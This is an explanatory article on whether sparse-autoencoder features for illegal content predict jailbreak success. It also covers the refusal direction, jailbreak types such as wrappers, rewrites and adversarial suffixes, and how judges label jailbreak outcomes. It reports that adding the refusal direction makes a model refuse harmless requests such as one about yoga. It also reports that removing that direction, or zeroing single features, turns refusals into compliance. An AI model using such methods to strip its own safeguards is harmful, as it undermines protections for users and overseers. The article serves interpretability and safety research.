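# Do sparse-autoencoder features for rule-breaking content predict whether a language model can be jailbroken?

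## Refusal, jailbreaks and sparse autoencoder features

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one short piece at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help selling drugs or removing the copy protection from a film. A jailbreak rewords such a request, or adds text around it, so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse.

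Interpretability researchers study a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, and dangerous and criminal content. Google DeepMind (2025) used a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails to illustrate a public collection of SAEs.

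A rule-breaking feature is any feature that activates most strongly on text about illegal or prohibited activity, such as piracy or drug dealing. It carries some information about the subject of a text, but it may or may not help predict how the model will respond and whether a jailbreak will work.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was already there in place. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

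$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The residual stream is the running total. Every sublayer reads from it and writes to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier sublayers wrote (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

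A prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty activation vectors at every layer. Because of attention, each vector can reflect everything earlier in the prompt, so a feature for piracy can be active on a word like "it".

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A single entry of an activation vector seldom corresponds to a concept. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries if each concept has its own direction and the directions lie almost at right angles to one another. An SAE is a way of searching for those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers into $m$ feature activations, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and its decoder turns the feature activations back into an approximation of $x$:

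$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ sets how much one feature activates, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature writes back. Training adjusts all these weights over a large body of ordinary text to make the following loss small:

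$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of feature activation, which makes the features sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. (Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the second term by the length of the feature's decoder vector. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors very long.) The loss has no term for concepts, so if a feature for piracy appears, it is because it helps to reconstruct activations with a small penalty.

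As a toy example, suppose activations have three entries, the dictionary has four features, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the decoder bias is zero. The activation is $x = (2.1,\ 0.7,\ 0.9)$.

| Feature | Direction | $x$ · direction | Encoder bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-protection bypass | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 | −0.10 | 2.0 |
| Software installation | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.14 | −0.14 | 1.0 |
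| Cake recipes | (0, 1, 0) | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Polish surnames | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.54 | −0.60 | 0 |

The last two sums come out negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The decoder then adds up the two active features:

$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,(1, 0, 0) + 1.0\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x} = (0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$, which gives a squared error of 0.03. Part of it comes from the penalty on activation. With $\lambda = 0.2$, raising the first activation from 2.0 to 2.1 would remove 0.01 of squared error but add 0.02 of penalty, so training keeps the activation too low. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a general fault of the penalty. Many newer SAEs avoid it by using a different activation function, JumpReLU, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse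 Autoencoders*. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, and the penalty counts active features regardless of how strongly they activate.

Real SAEs leave much more of the activations unexplained than the toy one. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was unexplained. Researchers who edit a feature usually compute this leftover first and add it back afterwards, so that the edit is the only change. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) does this. Adding the leftover back doesn't help a study that only reads features, which will miss anything in the leftover that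 helps decide a refusal.

### Why the middle layers

Anyone using SAEs also has to pick a layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Early layers deal more with local wording, and the last layers with predicting the next token. Assogba and colleagues also intervene near the middle, citing earlier work that found steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output) most effective in those layers.

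Reconstruction quality also varies with depth. He and colleagues replaced the activations of Qwen3-1.7B with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually improved. The middle layers are only a sensible default, and public SAE collections now make it easy to check other depths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

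### Where feature labels come from

Training produces numbered features without names. To name them, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect passages that activate a feature and ask a language model to summarise what the passages share. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. They put the cost at about $200 for a million features.

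A feature's label is a guess, and researchers can score it in different ways. Paulo and colleagues gave a second model the label and a mix of passages, and asked it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an older method, in which the model uses only the label to predict which tokens of a text will activate the feature.

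A feature's label depends heavily on which passages are used to write it, usually those with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are concise and fit those passages well but miss the rest of the feature's range, while passages spread over the whole range can produce labels too broad to be useful. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. Similarly, the label "software piracy" may be based on passages that activate the feature more strongly than a one-line user request ever does.

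Templeton and colleagues also distinguish between a feature's specificity and its sensitivity, a difference that its label can obscure. A feature is specific if the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active when the concept is present. They found sensitivity much harder to measure. For predicting jailbreaks, sensitivity matters at least as much as specificity, because an inactive piracy feature is poor evidence that a request is unrelated to piracy unless the feature is known to be sensitive.

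Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple description. Similarly, a refusal feature pushes the model towards declining a request, whatever the subject. It will often be active on harmful text, so a labelling model that is given only the text could easily describe it as a feature for crime.

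### Transcoders and neurons

An SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts the sublayer's output as a sum of a few active features.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP, with a single number as its activation. A neuron writes to the residual stream much as a feature does. Its contribution is its activation times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). That vector is part of the model's own weights, whereas a feature's direction is learned in a second training run. The number of neurons is fixed, but the designers of the second run choose how many features there will be and how strongly to encourage sparsity.

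Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning active on unrelated things. A famous example from an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Whether many neurons are polysemantic is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron may still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to say "John" in response to questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and questions about John the Ripper,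 a password-cracking program.

Transcoder features and neurons also overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features nearly copy single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies account for more than half of all feature activations. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but were more mixed over a wider range of activations. A rule-breaking feature may therefore nearly copy a single neuron, though an SAE on the residual stream can also find a direction to which many neurons and attention heads contribute.

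### Refusal training and the refusal direction

A model pretrained only on web text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards by training the model further on example conversations or on human preferences between replies. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that refusal first appeared as a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly. This further training changes what a model tends to say, but much of what the model learned about drugs or software protection stays in its weights, so a jailbreak can still extract it.

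In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the best-known account of how the habit looks from inside. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply begins. At each layer and each of those positions they took the average over the harmful prompts, $\mu$, and the average over the harmless ones, $\nu$, and subtracted:

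$$r = \mu - \nu$$

This gives many candidate vectors, and the refusal direction is the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

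The subtraction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including both their subject matter and how readily the model refuses them. Researchers called the result the refusal direction because of how the model behaved when they removed or added it.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities. The paper's SAE analysis suggests that the categories share a core of refusal features, while other features are specific to particular categories and shape the style of the refusal. Adding any of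 the directions had much the same effect on behaviour, so the single direction of 2024 is still a good summary of how one can control refusal in a model, but a less accurate description of how the model represents refusal.

### Wrapper attacks and rewriting attacks

Assogba and colleagues sort jailbreaks into two types. A wrapper attack puts the harmful request, word for word, inside a larger prompt such as a role-play template. Adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker finds with a search procedure and appends to the request, also leave the request intact. A rewriting attack rephrases the request, often with the help of another language model, and may present it as part of a persuasive argument or split it into pieces.

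A wrapper attack leaves the words of the request unchanged, so a researcher can compare a feature's activation on those words with and without the wrapper and attribute any difference to the surrounding text. A rewriting attack replaces the words, which rules out this comparison. If a piracy feature is weaker after the rewrite, the model may no longer represent the subject, or the new wording may just mention it less directly, and the activation alone isn't enough to determine which.

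### The hypothesis

The simplest hypothesis is that the more strongly a request activates a model's rule-breaking feature, the more reliably the model will refuse it, even under a jailbreak attempt. Attacks should then succeed mostly when the feature is only weakly active.

We might expect this because a model cannot refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones unless something in its activations separates them. Yeo and colleagues describe harm features as feeding into refusal features. Dunefsky and colleagues give a formula for such a link in transcoders, in which an earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is its activation times a fixed number that depends only on the two features' weights. If that number is positive for a piracy feature and a later refusal feature, doubling the piracy feature's activation doubles its contribution to the refusal feature.

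The expectation could fail because the formula covers only a direct link at a single token, whereas the words about piracy sit in the middle of the prompt and the model commits to a refusal at the start of its reply. Attention has to carry the signal between them, past any text an attacker has added. Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes, as Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a worrying feature, since representing lies is different from telling them. Likewise, a model can represent piracy without being about to refuse a request. For example, a news report on piracy can also activate the feature.

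Whether the rule-breaking feature predicts a jailbreak therefore depends largely on how the attack works. An attack that disguises the request should weaken the feature, so a low activation would be a warning sign. If an attack instead leaves the feature unchanged and disrupts a later step, the activation stays high while the model complies, and anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the model to refuse.

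## Stating what is to be predicted

The claim that a rule-breaking feature predicts susceptibility to jailbreaks can mean at least four things. Testing each one requires different data, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

| Claim | What should hold | Data needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The feature separates harmful requests from harmless ones | Requests of both kinds, without replies | Similar activations on both |
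| Outcome | Among harmful requests, the feature separates those the model will refuse from those it will answer | Harmful requests to one model, with a label for each reply | Similar activations on refused and answered requests |
| Model comparison | The feature separates weaker models from stronger ones | For many models, the activation of a comparable feature and the share of attacks that succeed | No relation between the two across models |
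| Causal | Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses | Replies to the same prompts with and without the change | No larger effect than from changing random features |

A detection claim concerns only the requests, so it can be true of a model that never refuses anything. The hardest cases for it are harmless prompts on the same subjects as the rule-breaking requests, such as a question about how the police investigate piracy.

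The hypothesis that a strongly active feature makes refusal more likely is an outcome claim. Testing it requires a reasonable number of both refused and answered requests, ideally all from the same kind of attack. Suppose that rewriting attacks weaken the feature and often succeed, while wrapper attacks don't change it and seldom succeed. Low activation will correlate with success in the combined data, even if it doesn't help predict which attempts succeed within either kind of attack. The feature would then only distinguish the two kinds of attack, which anyone could do by reading the prompts.

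In a comparison between models, each model is one data point, so sending thousands of prompts to five models still yields only five data points. The comparison also requires a feature that is comparable across models. Each SAE is trained separately, so a piracy feature in one model may have no exact counterpart in another, and an activation of 10 may not mean the same thing in both.

The other half of the comparison is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a model gives harmful help. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these rates makes sense only if they measure the same thing, which requires matching goals, conditions and criteria for success, as well as a valid way of judging success. Rates may differ, for example, in how many attempts they allow. A model that complies on 5% of independent attempts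 will comply at least once in 50 attempts 92% of the time, so a rate that counts any success in 50 attempts is of little use for comparison with a single-attempt rate. Models with similar overall rates may also fail on different attacks, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports such differences even between models with the same training.

A method that predicts jailbreak outcomes well may still compare overall robustness poorly. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) separated successful from failed jailbreaks very accurately, but it was not trained to measure overall robustness, which the paper examines separately.

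Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, give a reason to distinguish how well a feature detects harmful requests from how much it contributes to refusal. They ranked 50 transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B by how consistently each was more active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones. They then set one feature at a time to zero. By their count, zeroing the feature ranked 41st turned 79% of refusals into compliance, and zeroing the one ranked 49th turned 65%, so a feature's rank was a poor guide to its effect on refusal.

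A causal claim can also be true when the outcome claim is false. If refusal depends on a feature that is equally active on every harmful request, removing the feature will stop refusals, but its activation does not help predict which of those requests the model refuses.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher gives a model 1,000 prompts and records whether a feature for piracy and drugs is active on each. Half of the prompts are harmless, and 100 of those discuss piracy or drugs. The other 500 are harmful requests, of which the model refuses 350 and answers 150.

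| Prompts | Number | Feature active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, other subjects | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Harmless, about piracy or drugs | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Harmful, refused | 350 | 315 | 90% |
| Harmful, jailbreak succeeded | 150 | 135 | 90% |

Over all 1,000 prompts, the success rates with the feature active and inactive are:

$$\frac{135}{530} = 25.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{15}{470} = 3.2\%$$

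Successful jailbreaks are eight times as common where the feature is active, so it would be tempting to report that the feature predicts susceptibility. Among the harmful prompts alone, however, the two rates are equal:

$$\frac{135}{450} = \frac{15}{50} = 30\%$$

The feature does not help predict which harmful requests will succeed. The gap in the pooled data comes entirely from the harmless prompts, which can't be successful jailbreaks and mostly leave the feature inactive. The refusal rate also differs by a factor of eight, at 59.4% when the feature is active and 7.4% when it is not. The pooled data would therefore support the claim that the feature predicts refusal just as strongly as the claim that it predicts jailbreaks, because the feature only identifies the prompts on which either could happen.

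The researcher can also widen the pooled gap without changing the model or the attacks. Adding 1,000 harmless prompts about cooking or the weather would lower the success rate where the feature is inactive from 3.2% to 1.0%.

The AUROC is a common summary of such results. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. In this example, the feature has an AUROC of 0.87 for separating harmful from harmless prompts, 0.72 for separating successful jailbreaks from all other prompts, and 0.50 for separating successful jailbreaks from refused requests. Only the last figure is relevant to the outcome claim.

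Equal rates in a sample of this size do not rule out a modest difference. With 15 successes among the 50 harmful prompts where the feature is inactive, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The example also records only whether the feature is active. The feature could be more strongly active on the requests that the model refuses, so a real test should also compare activation strength.

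### Labelling the outcomes

The example assumes that the model either refuses each harmful request or helps with it, and that the researcher knows which. In practice, a person or an automated grader has to label each reply.

A simple way to check for a jailbreak is to search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help". Yeo and colleagues found that this can detect refusals, but that the absence of such a phrase is poor evidence of a jailbreak. They give three examples from Llama 3.1 8B, produced by altering the model's features more strongly than in their main experiments. Asked for instructions for making a toxic pesticide, the model repeated one word over and over. Asked about starting an illegal brothel, it gave generic advice on small businesses. Asked for places that buy stolen cars, it listed ordinary car auctions, all with the same address. None of these replies contains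 a refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts all three as jailbreaks.

Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, was also unreliable on such replies. Yeo and colleagues write in their main text that it often gives low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant output, but in their appendix that it often flags nonsense as unsafe. Either error would distort a success rate. They instead chose the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, because its prompt is designed to filter out irrelevant and harmless output. The classifier marked all three examples as unsuccessful.

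A jailbreak can fail without the model refusing. A model that repeats one word has neither refused nor helped, but a study with only two labels will count the reply as safe. This is especially risky when researchers alter features, because a change that ruins the model's output can look like one that makes it safer. A study of refusal therefore needs at least a third label, for replies that neither refuse nor help.

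Repetition can cause the opposite error. Base models, which have had no chat training, often continue a prompt by repeating it, and a judge model may classify the repeated harmful request as compliance. Swain and Dutta therefore instructed their judge, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, to treat literal repetition as a non-response. The judge gave each of 86,157 prompts one of three labels: benign, harmful and refused, or successful jailbreak.

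These labels depend partly on the model's reply as well as the request. Swain and Dutta gave both main models the same prompts, but the judge labelled 50.0% of them benign for Gemma-2-2B and 39.9% for Qwen3-8B. Thousands of prompts must therefore have counted as harmful for one model and benign for the other. To compare outcomes among harmful requests, a researcher should decide which requests are harmful before looking at any replies.

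Swain and Dutta also compared their judge with two others, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair of judges agreed on 93.6% to 96.5% of the labels for successful jailbreaks, but on only 85.6% to 94.2% of the labels for refusals. Agreement on refusals was lowest for Gemma-2-2B, a base model that tends to deflect or echo a request rather than refuse it outright. For example, its two replies to an instruction to share pirated software neither refused nor helped. The first was about a company accused of spying on users, and the second, written with one feature set to zero, was about a company accused of selling fake software.

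### Checking the judges

Automated judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them, including the HarmBench classifier and a version of Llama Guard, with human labels on replies to attacks. The judges' overall accuracy was close to chance, and for several of the harmful requests they were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the humans.

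That result applies to hard cases, because another automated judge had already marked every reply in the sample as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that judges usually get right. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that the HarmBench classifier matched the majority of human labellers on 90% of 596 replies from HarmBench's own validation set.

Gao also measured precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful replies but also flagged some harmless ones. Gao prompted three small general-purpose models to act as judges. Their precision was similar or higher (0.81 to 0.94), but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Gao did not tune the prompts, which may explain some of the misses. In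 the invented example, where the true success rate is 30%, the measured rate would be about 40% with the HarmBench classifier's error rates and about 2% with those of the lowest-recall judge.

Judging errors that are unrelated to the feature tend to hide a real difference between refused and answered requests, but errors related to the feature can create a false one. Suppose that, where the feature is active, the judge in the invented example mistakes 45 of the 315 refusals for help, perhaps because they discuss piracy at length, and that it makes no other errors. The measured success rate then rises to 40% (180 of 450) where the feature is active and stays at 30% where it is not, so the feature seems to predict jailbreaks. A researcher can catch this by hand-labeling a sample of replies both where the feature is active and where it is not, including some that the judge marked as refusals.

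Attacks that make many attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies, independently each time, has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one reply in 100 attempts. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, which keeps trying small variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision.

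Human labellers also need a definition of success. Schwinn and colleagues used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and counted partial compliance or above as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not work. This suits a study of refusal, which measures whether the model tries to help. A study of real-world harm would also have to check whether the instructions work.

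Even a correct label describes only one reply, and the model might reply differently to the same prompt another time. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 harmful requests. None gave a harmful reply when it always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then followed other likely continuations up to a limited length and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. A study that recorded only this one reply per prompt would count every request as refused. Sampling several replies to each prompt and recording the harmful share would give the feature a more informative outcome to predict.

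## Finding features for rule-breaking content

SAE dictionaries have tens of thousands to millions of features, so a researcher has to choose a shortlist before testing any of the four claims. The choice can depend on which texts activate a feature, which direction it writes into the residual stream, or how much it seems to affect the reply. These criteria tend to select different features. Searching for features that activate on text about drugs finds drug features, while searching for features that resemble the refusal direction mostly finds refusal features. A result for refusal features may not hold for drug features.

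### Searching the labels

The quickest method is to search the labels for words such as "piracy". Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, has several examples from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The third column lists some words that each feature's direction makes more likely in the output.

| Layer | Label (shortened) | Words it promotes | Share of tokens on which it is active |
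|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital piracy | piracy, pirates, plunder, infringement | 0.008% |
| 1 | Illegal or forbidden activities, especially drugs or trade | illicit, trafficking, smuggling, narcotics | 0.011% |
| 3 | Digital rights management and ransomware | DRM, extortion, piracy, encrypt | 0.008% |

The piracy feature also promotes "pirates" and "plunder", so it may cover piracy at sea as well as copied software. The layer-3 feature on Neuronpedia combines copy protection with ransomware, perhaps because both lock people out of files. Based on Neuronpedia's figures, the illegal-trade feature is active on about one token in 9,000. GPT-2 small had no refusal training, and layers 1 and 3 are close to the input. These examples therefore show that SAEs can find features for rule-breaking content, but they can't show whether such features are related to refusal.

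In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for biological weapons, scam emails and backdoors in code. The backdoor feature was also active on images of hidden cameras. The team mostly searched by running prompts and checking which features were most active on a relevant word. The most active features often reflected punctuation or syntax, so the team kept those that were active on every prompt in a set about the concept and inactive on unrelated prompts.

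Searching labels can miss features that matter for refusal, so Yeo and colleagues first looked for features that affect refusal and then read their labels. One refusal feature they found in Llama 3.1 8B has a label about advertising and promotional content, so a label search for crime or refusal would have missed it.

### Why rare topics are poorly covered

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, although the model could list every borough. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often the concept appeared in the training data. As a rule of thumb, an SAE with $N$ features that ever activate had an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appeared about once in $N$ tokens. Their largest SAE had about 12 million such features.

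If the same rule held for the GPT-2 SAEs, which have 24,576 features per layer, a concept would have to appear about once in 25,000 tokens to get its own feature. Piracy in general probably appears that often, since its feature is active on one token in 12,500, but modifying a particular games console to run copied discs almost certainly doesn't.

When an SAE has no feature for a concept, the model may still represent that concept through several broader features. For instance, features for software, locks and removal might together represent copy-protection bypass. Larger SAEs instead split a concept into several narrower features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three Claude SAEs became two in the next and eleven in the largest. A researcher who tracks only one of several piracy features may therefore find it inactive on a request that strongly activates another.

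One remedy is to train the SAE on more text about the rare topics. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and replies about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, but not piracy or drugs. It released 1,758 labelled safety features, 309 of them about pornography.

The number of safety features found also depended on how many features the SAE could use at once. At layer 17, an SAE on the MLP output that used 200 features at a time yielded 1,160 safety features. One that used 2,000 at a time yielded none, even though its reconstruction error was nearly 50 times lower. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE will have usable rule-breaking features.

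### Comparing activations on two sets of prompts

A researcher can also let the prompts select the features. The simplest score for feature $i$ is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

Yeo and colleagues scored each feature by its highest activation in a prompt, because averaging over the tokens worked much worse. But the features chosen this way were often irrelevant. When they altered these chosen features in Gemma 2 2B, the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 62.2% to 23.2%. Altering the features chosen by their own method lowered it only to 60.1%.

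Swain and Dutta tried two simple ways of ranking features on Gemma-2-2B, and each had a different fault. The first ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on benign ones. It favoured features that were common in both groups and hardly differed in activation strength. The second ranked features by the difference in strength, which favoured flukes. All of its top 50 features were active very strongly, but on only one to three refused prompts and no benign ones.

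Their solution combines frequency with strength. They define a feature's activation mass on a group of prompts $c$ as the number of prompts on which it is active multiplied by its mean activation on those prompts:

$$M_c(i) = N_{c,i}\,\bar a_{c,i}$$

The filter keeps only features that are active on at least ten refused prompts and have at least 1.5 times as much mass on refused prompts as on benign ones.

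| Invented feature | Refused prompts | Benign prompts | Mass on refused | Mass on benign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 7,000 at mean 10.3 | 6,000 at mean 10.0 | 72,100 | 60,000 | Dropped, ratio 1.2 |
| An odd phrase | 1 at 198 | None | 198 | 0 | Dropped, too few prompts |
| Drug dealing | 900 at mean 20 | 300 at mean 12 | 18,000 | 3,600 | Kept, ratio 5 |

The filter then ranks the remaining features by Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference in mean activation by the typical spread between prompts, $s_i$:

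$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_{\text{refused},i} - \bar a_{\text{benign},i}}{s_i}$$

If the drug-dealing feature's activations have a spread of 16, its $d$ is $(20-12)/16 = 0.5$. A few extreme activations would raise both the mean and the spread, so they would help a feature less in a ranking by $d$ than in a ranking by strength alone.

On Qwen3-8B, the filter reduced the features as follows:

| Step | Features left |
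|---|---|
| Active on at least one prompt | 35,831 |
| Active on at least 10 refused prompts | 3,015 |
| More mass on refused than on benign prompts | 1,670 |
| At least 1.5 times as much mass on refused prompts | 1,080 |
| Highest Cohen's $d$ | 50 |

The third step is redundant because any feature that passes the fourth also passes the third. The starting number is small for a model with about 5.9 million transcoder features, partly because the researchers recorded only the 100 most active features per prompt at each layer. A feature that is weakly active on every piracy request might therefore never be counted.

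The filter takes less than a minute on previously recorded activations, but it doesn't distinguish rule-breaking features from refusal features, because both are more active on refused requests than on benign ones. All 50 candidates on Qwen3-8B come from the last seven of its 36 layers, and about half come from the last layer, where features have more to do with the next word than with the subject of the prompt. The filter also doesn't use successful jailbreaks, so passing it is no evidence that a feature predicts them.

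Broadly active features may still be worth picking. Swain and Dutta illustrate the fault in ranking by frequency with a Gemma feature that is active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones. Yet the same feature is among their final candidates for that model, and it has the largest effect on refusal of any they list from that run.

### When a strong contrast is only a topic cue

Any difference between two sets of prompts can put a feature at the top of such a ranking, including a difference in subject that has nothing to do with the model's decision. For example, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The model refused by saying it didn't know something, not for safety reasons, but the method of finding features is the same.

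Kazei searched 32,768 SAE features for one that marks a wrong answer. The feature that best separated wrong answers from correct ones was active on 22% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones, but it responded to words about winning awards. The model was bad at questions about old film awards, so this feature was active more often on its mistakes. The next features in the ranking included one for Nobel Prizes and one for questions that begin with a date.

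Comparing questions within a broad category did not solve the problem. The award feature still ranked first when Kazei looked only at questions about events before the model's knowledge cutoff, because that group also included the obscure award questions. Similarly, if a model were easier to jailbreak on piracy than on weapons, a piracy feature would seem to predict jailbreak success even if it only identified the topic.

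The wording of prompts can mislead in the same way about what a feature represents. Swain and Dutta describe a Gemma feature whose removal led the model to comply with requests about pirated software, drug information, conspiracy theories and hate speech. Nearly all of these requests began with "share" or "spread". The feature may represent the distribution of harmful material, as they suggest, or it may largely represent those two verbs.

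Closely matched prompts reduce the risk. Weng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each query to remove the concept of interest and keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible. For $n$ such pairs, they counted how many original queries ($A$) and how many rewritten ones ($B$) activated a feature, and kept features that scored highly on both of these measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{A}{n}$$

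A feature that is active on 300 of 1,000 drug queries and on 100 of the rewritten ones has a precision of 75% and a recall of 30%, so it is fairly specific to drugs but misses most drug queries. This method is well suited to finding features for rule-breaking content because it never uses the model's replies, so it does not favour features linked to refusal.

### Similarity to the refusal direction

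Other methods start from refusal. One of them compares the direction that a feature writes, its decoder vector $d_i$, with the refusal direction $r$:

$$\cos(d_i, r) = \frac{d_i \cdot r}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the feature's direction and the refusal direction point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Computing it requires no new prompts once the refusal direction is known, but it measures only a feature's direct contribution to the refusal direction. A piracy feature in an early layer could be at right angles to the refusal direction and still cause refusals by activating other features in later layers.

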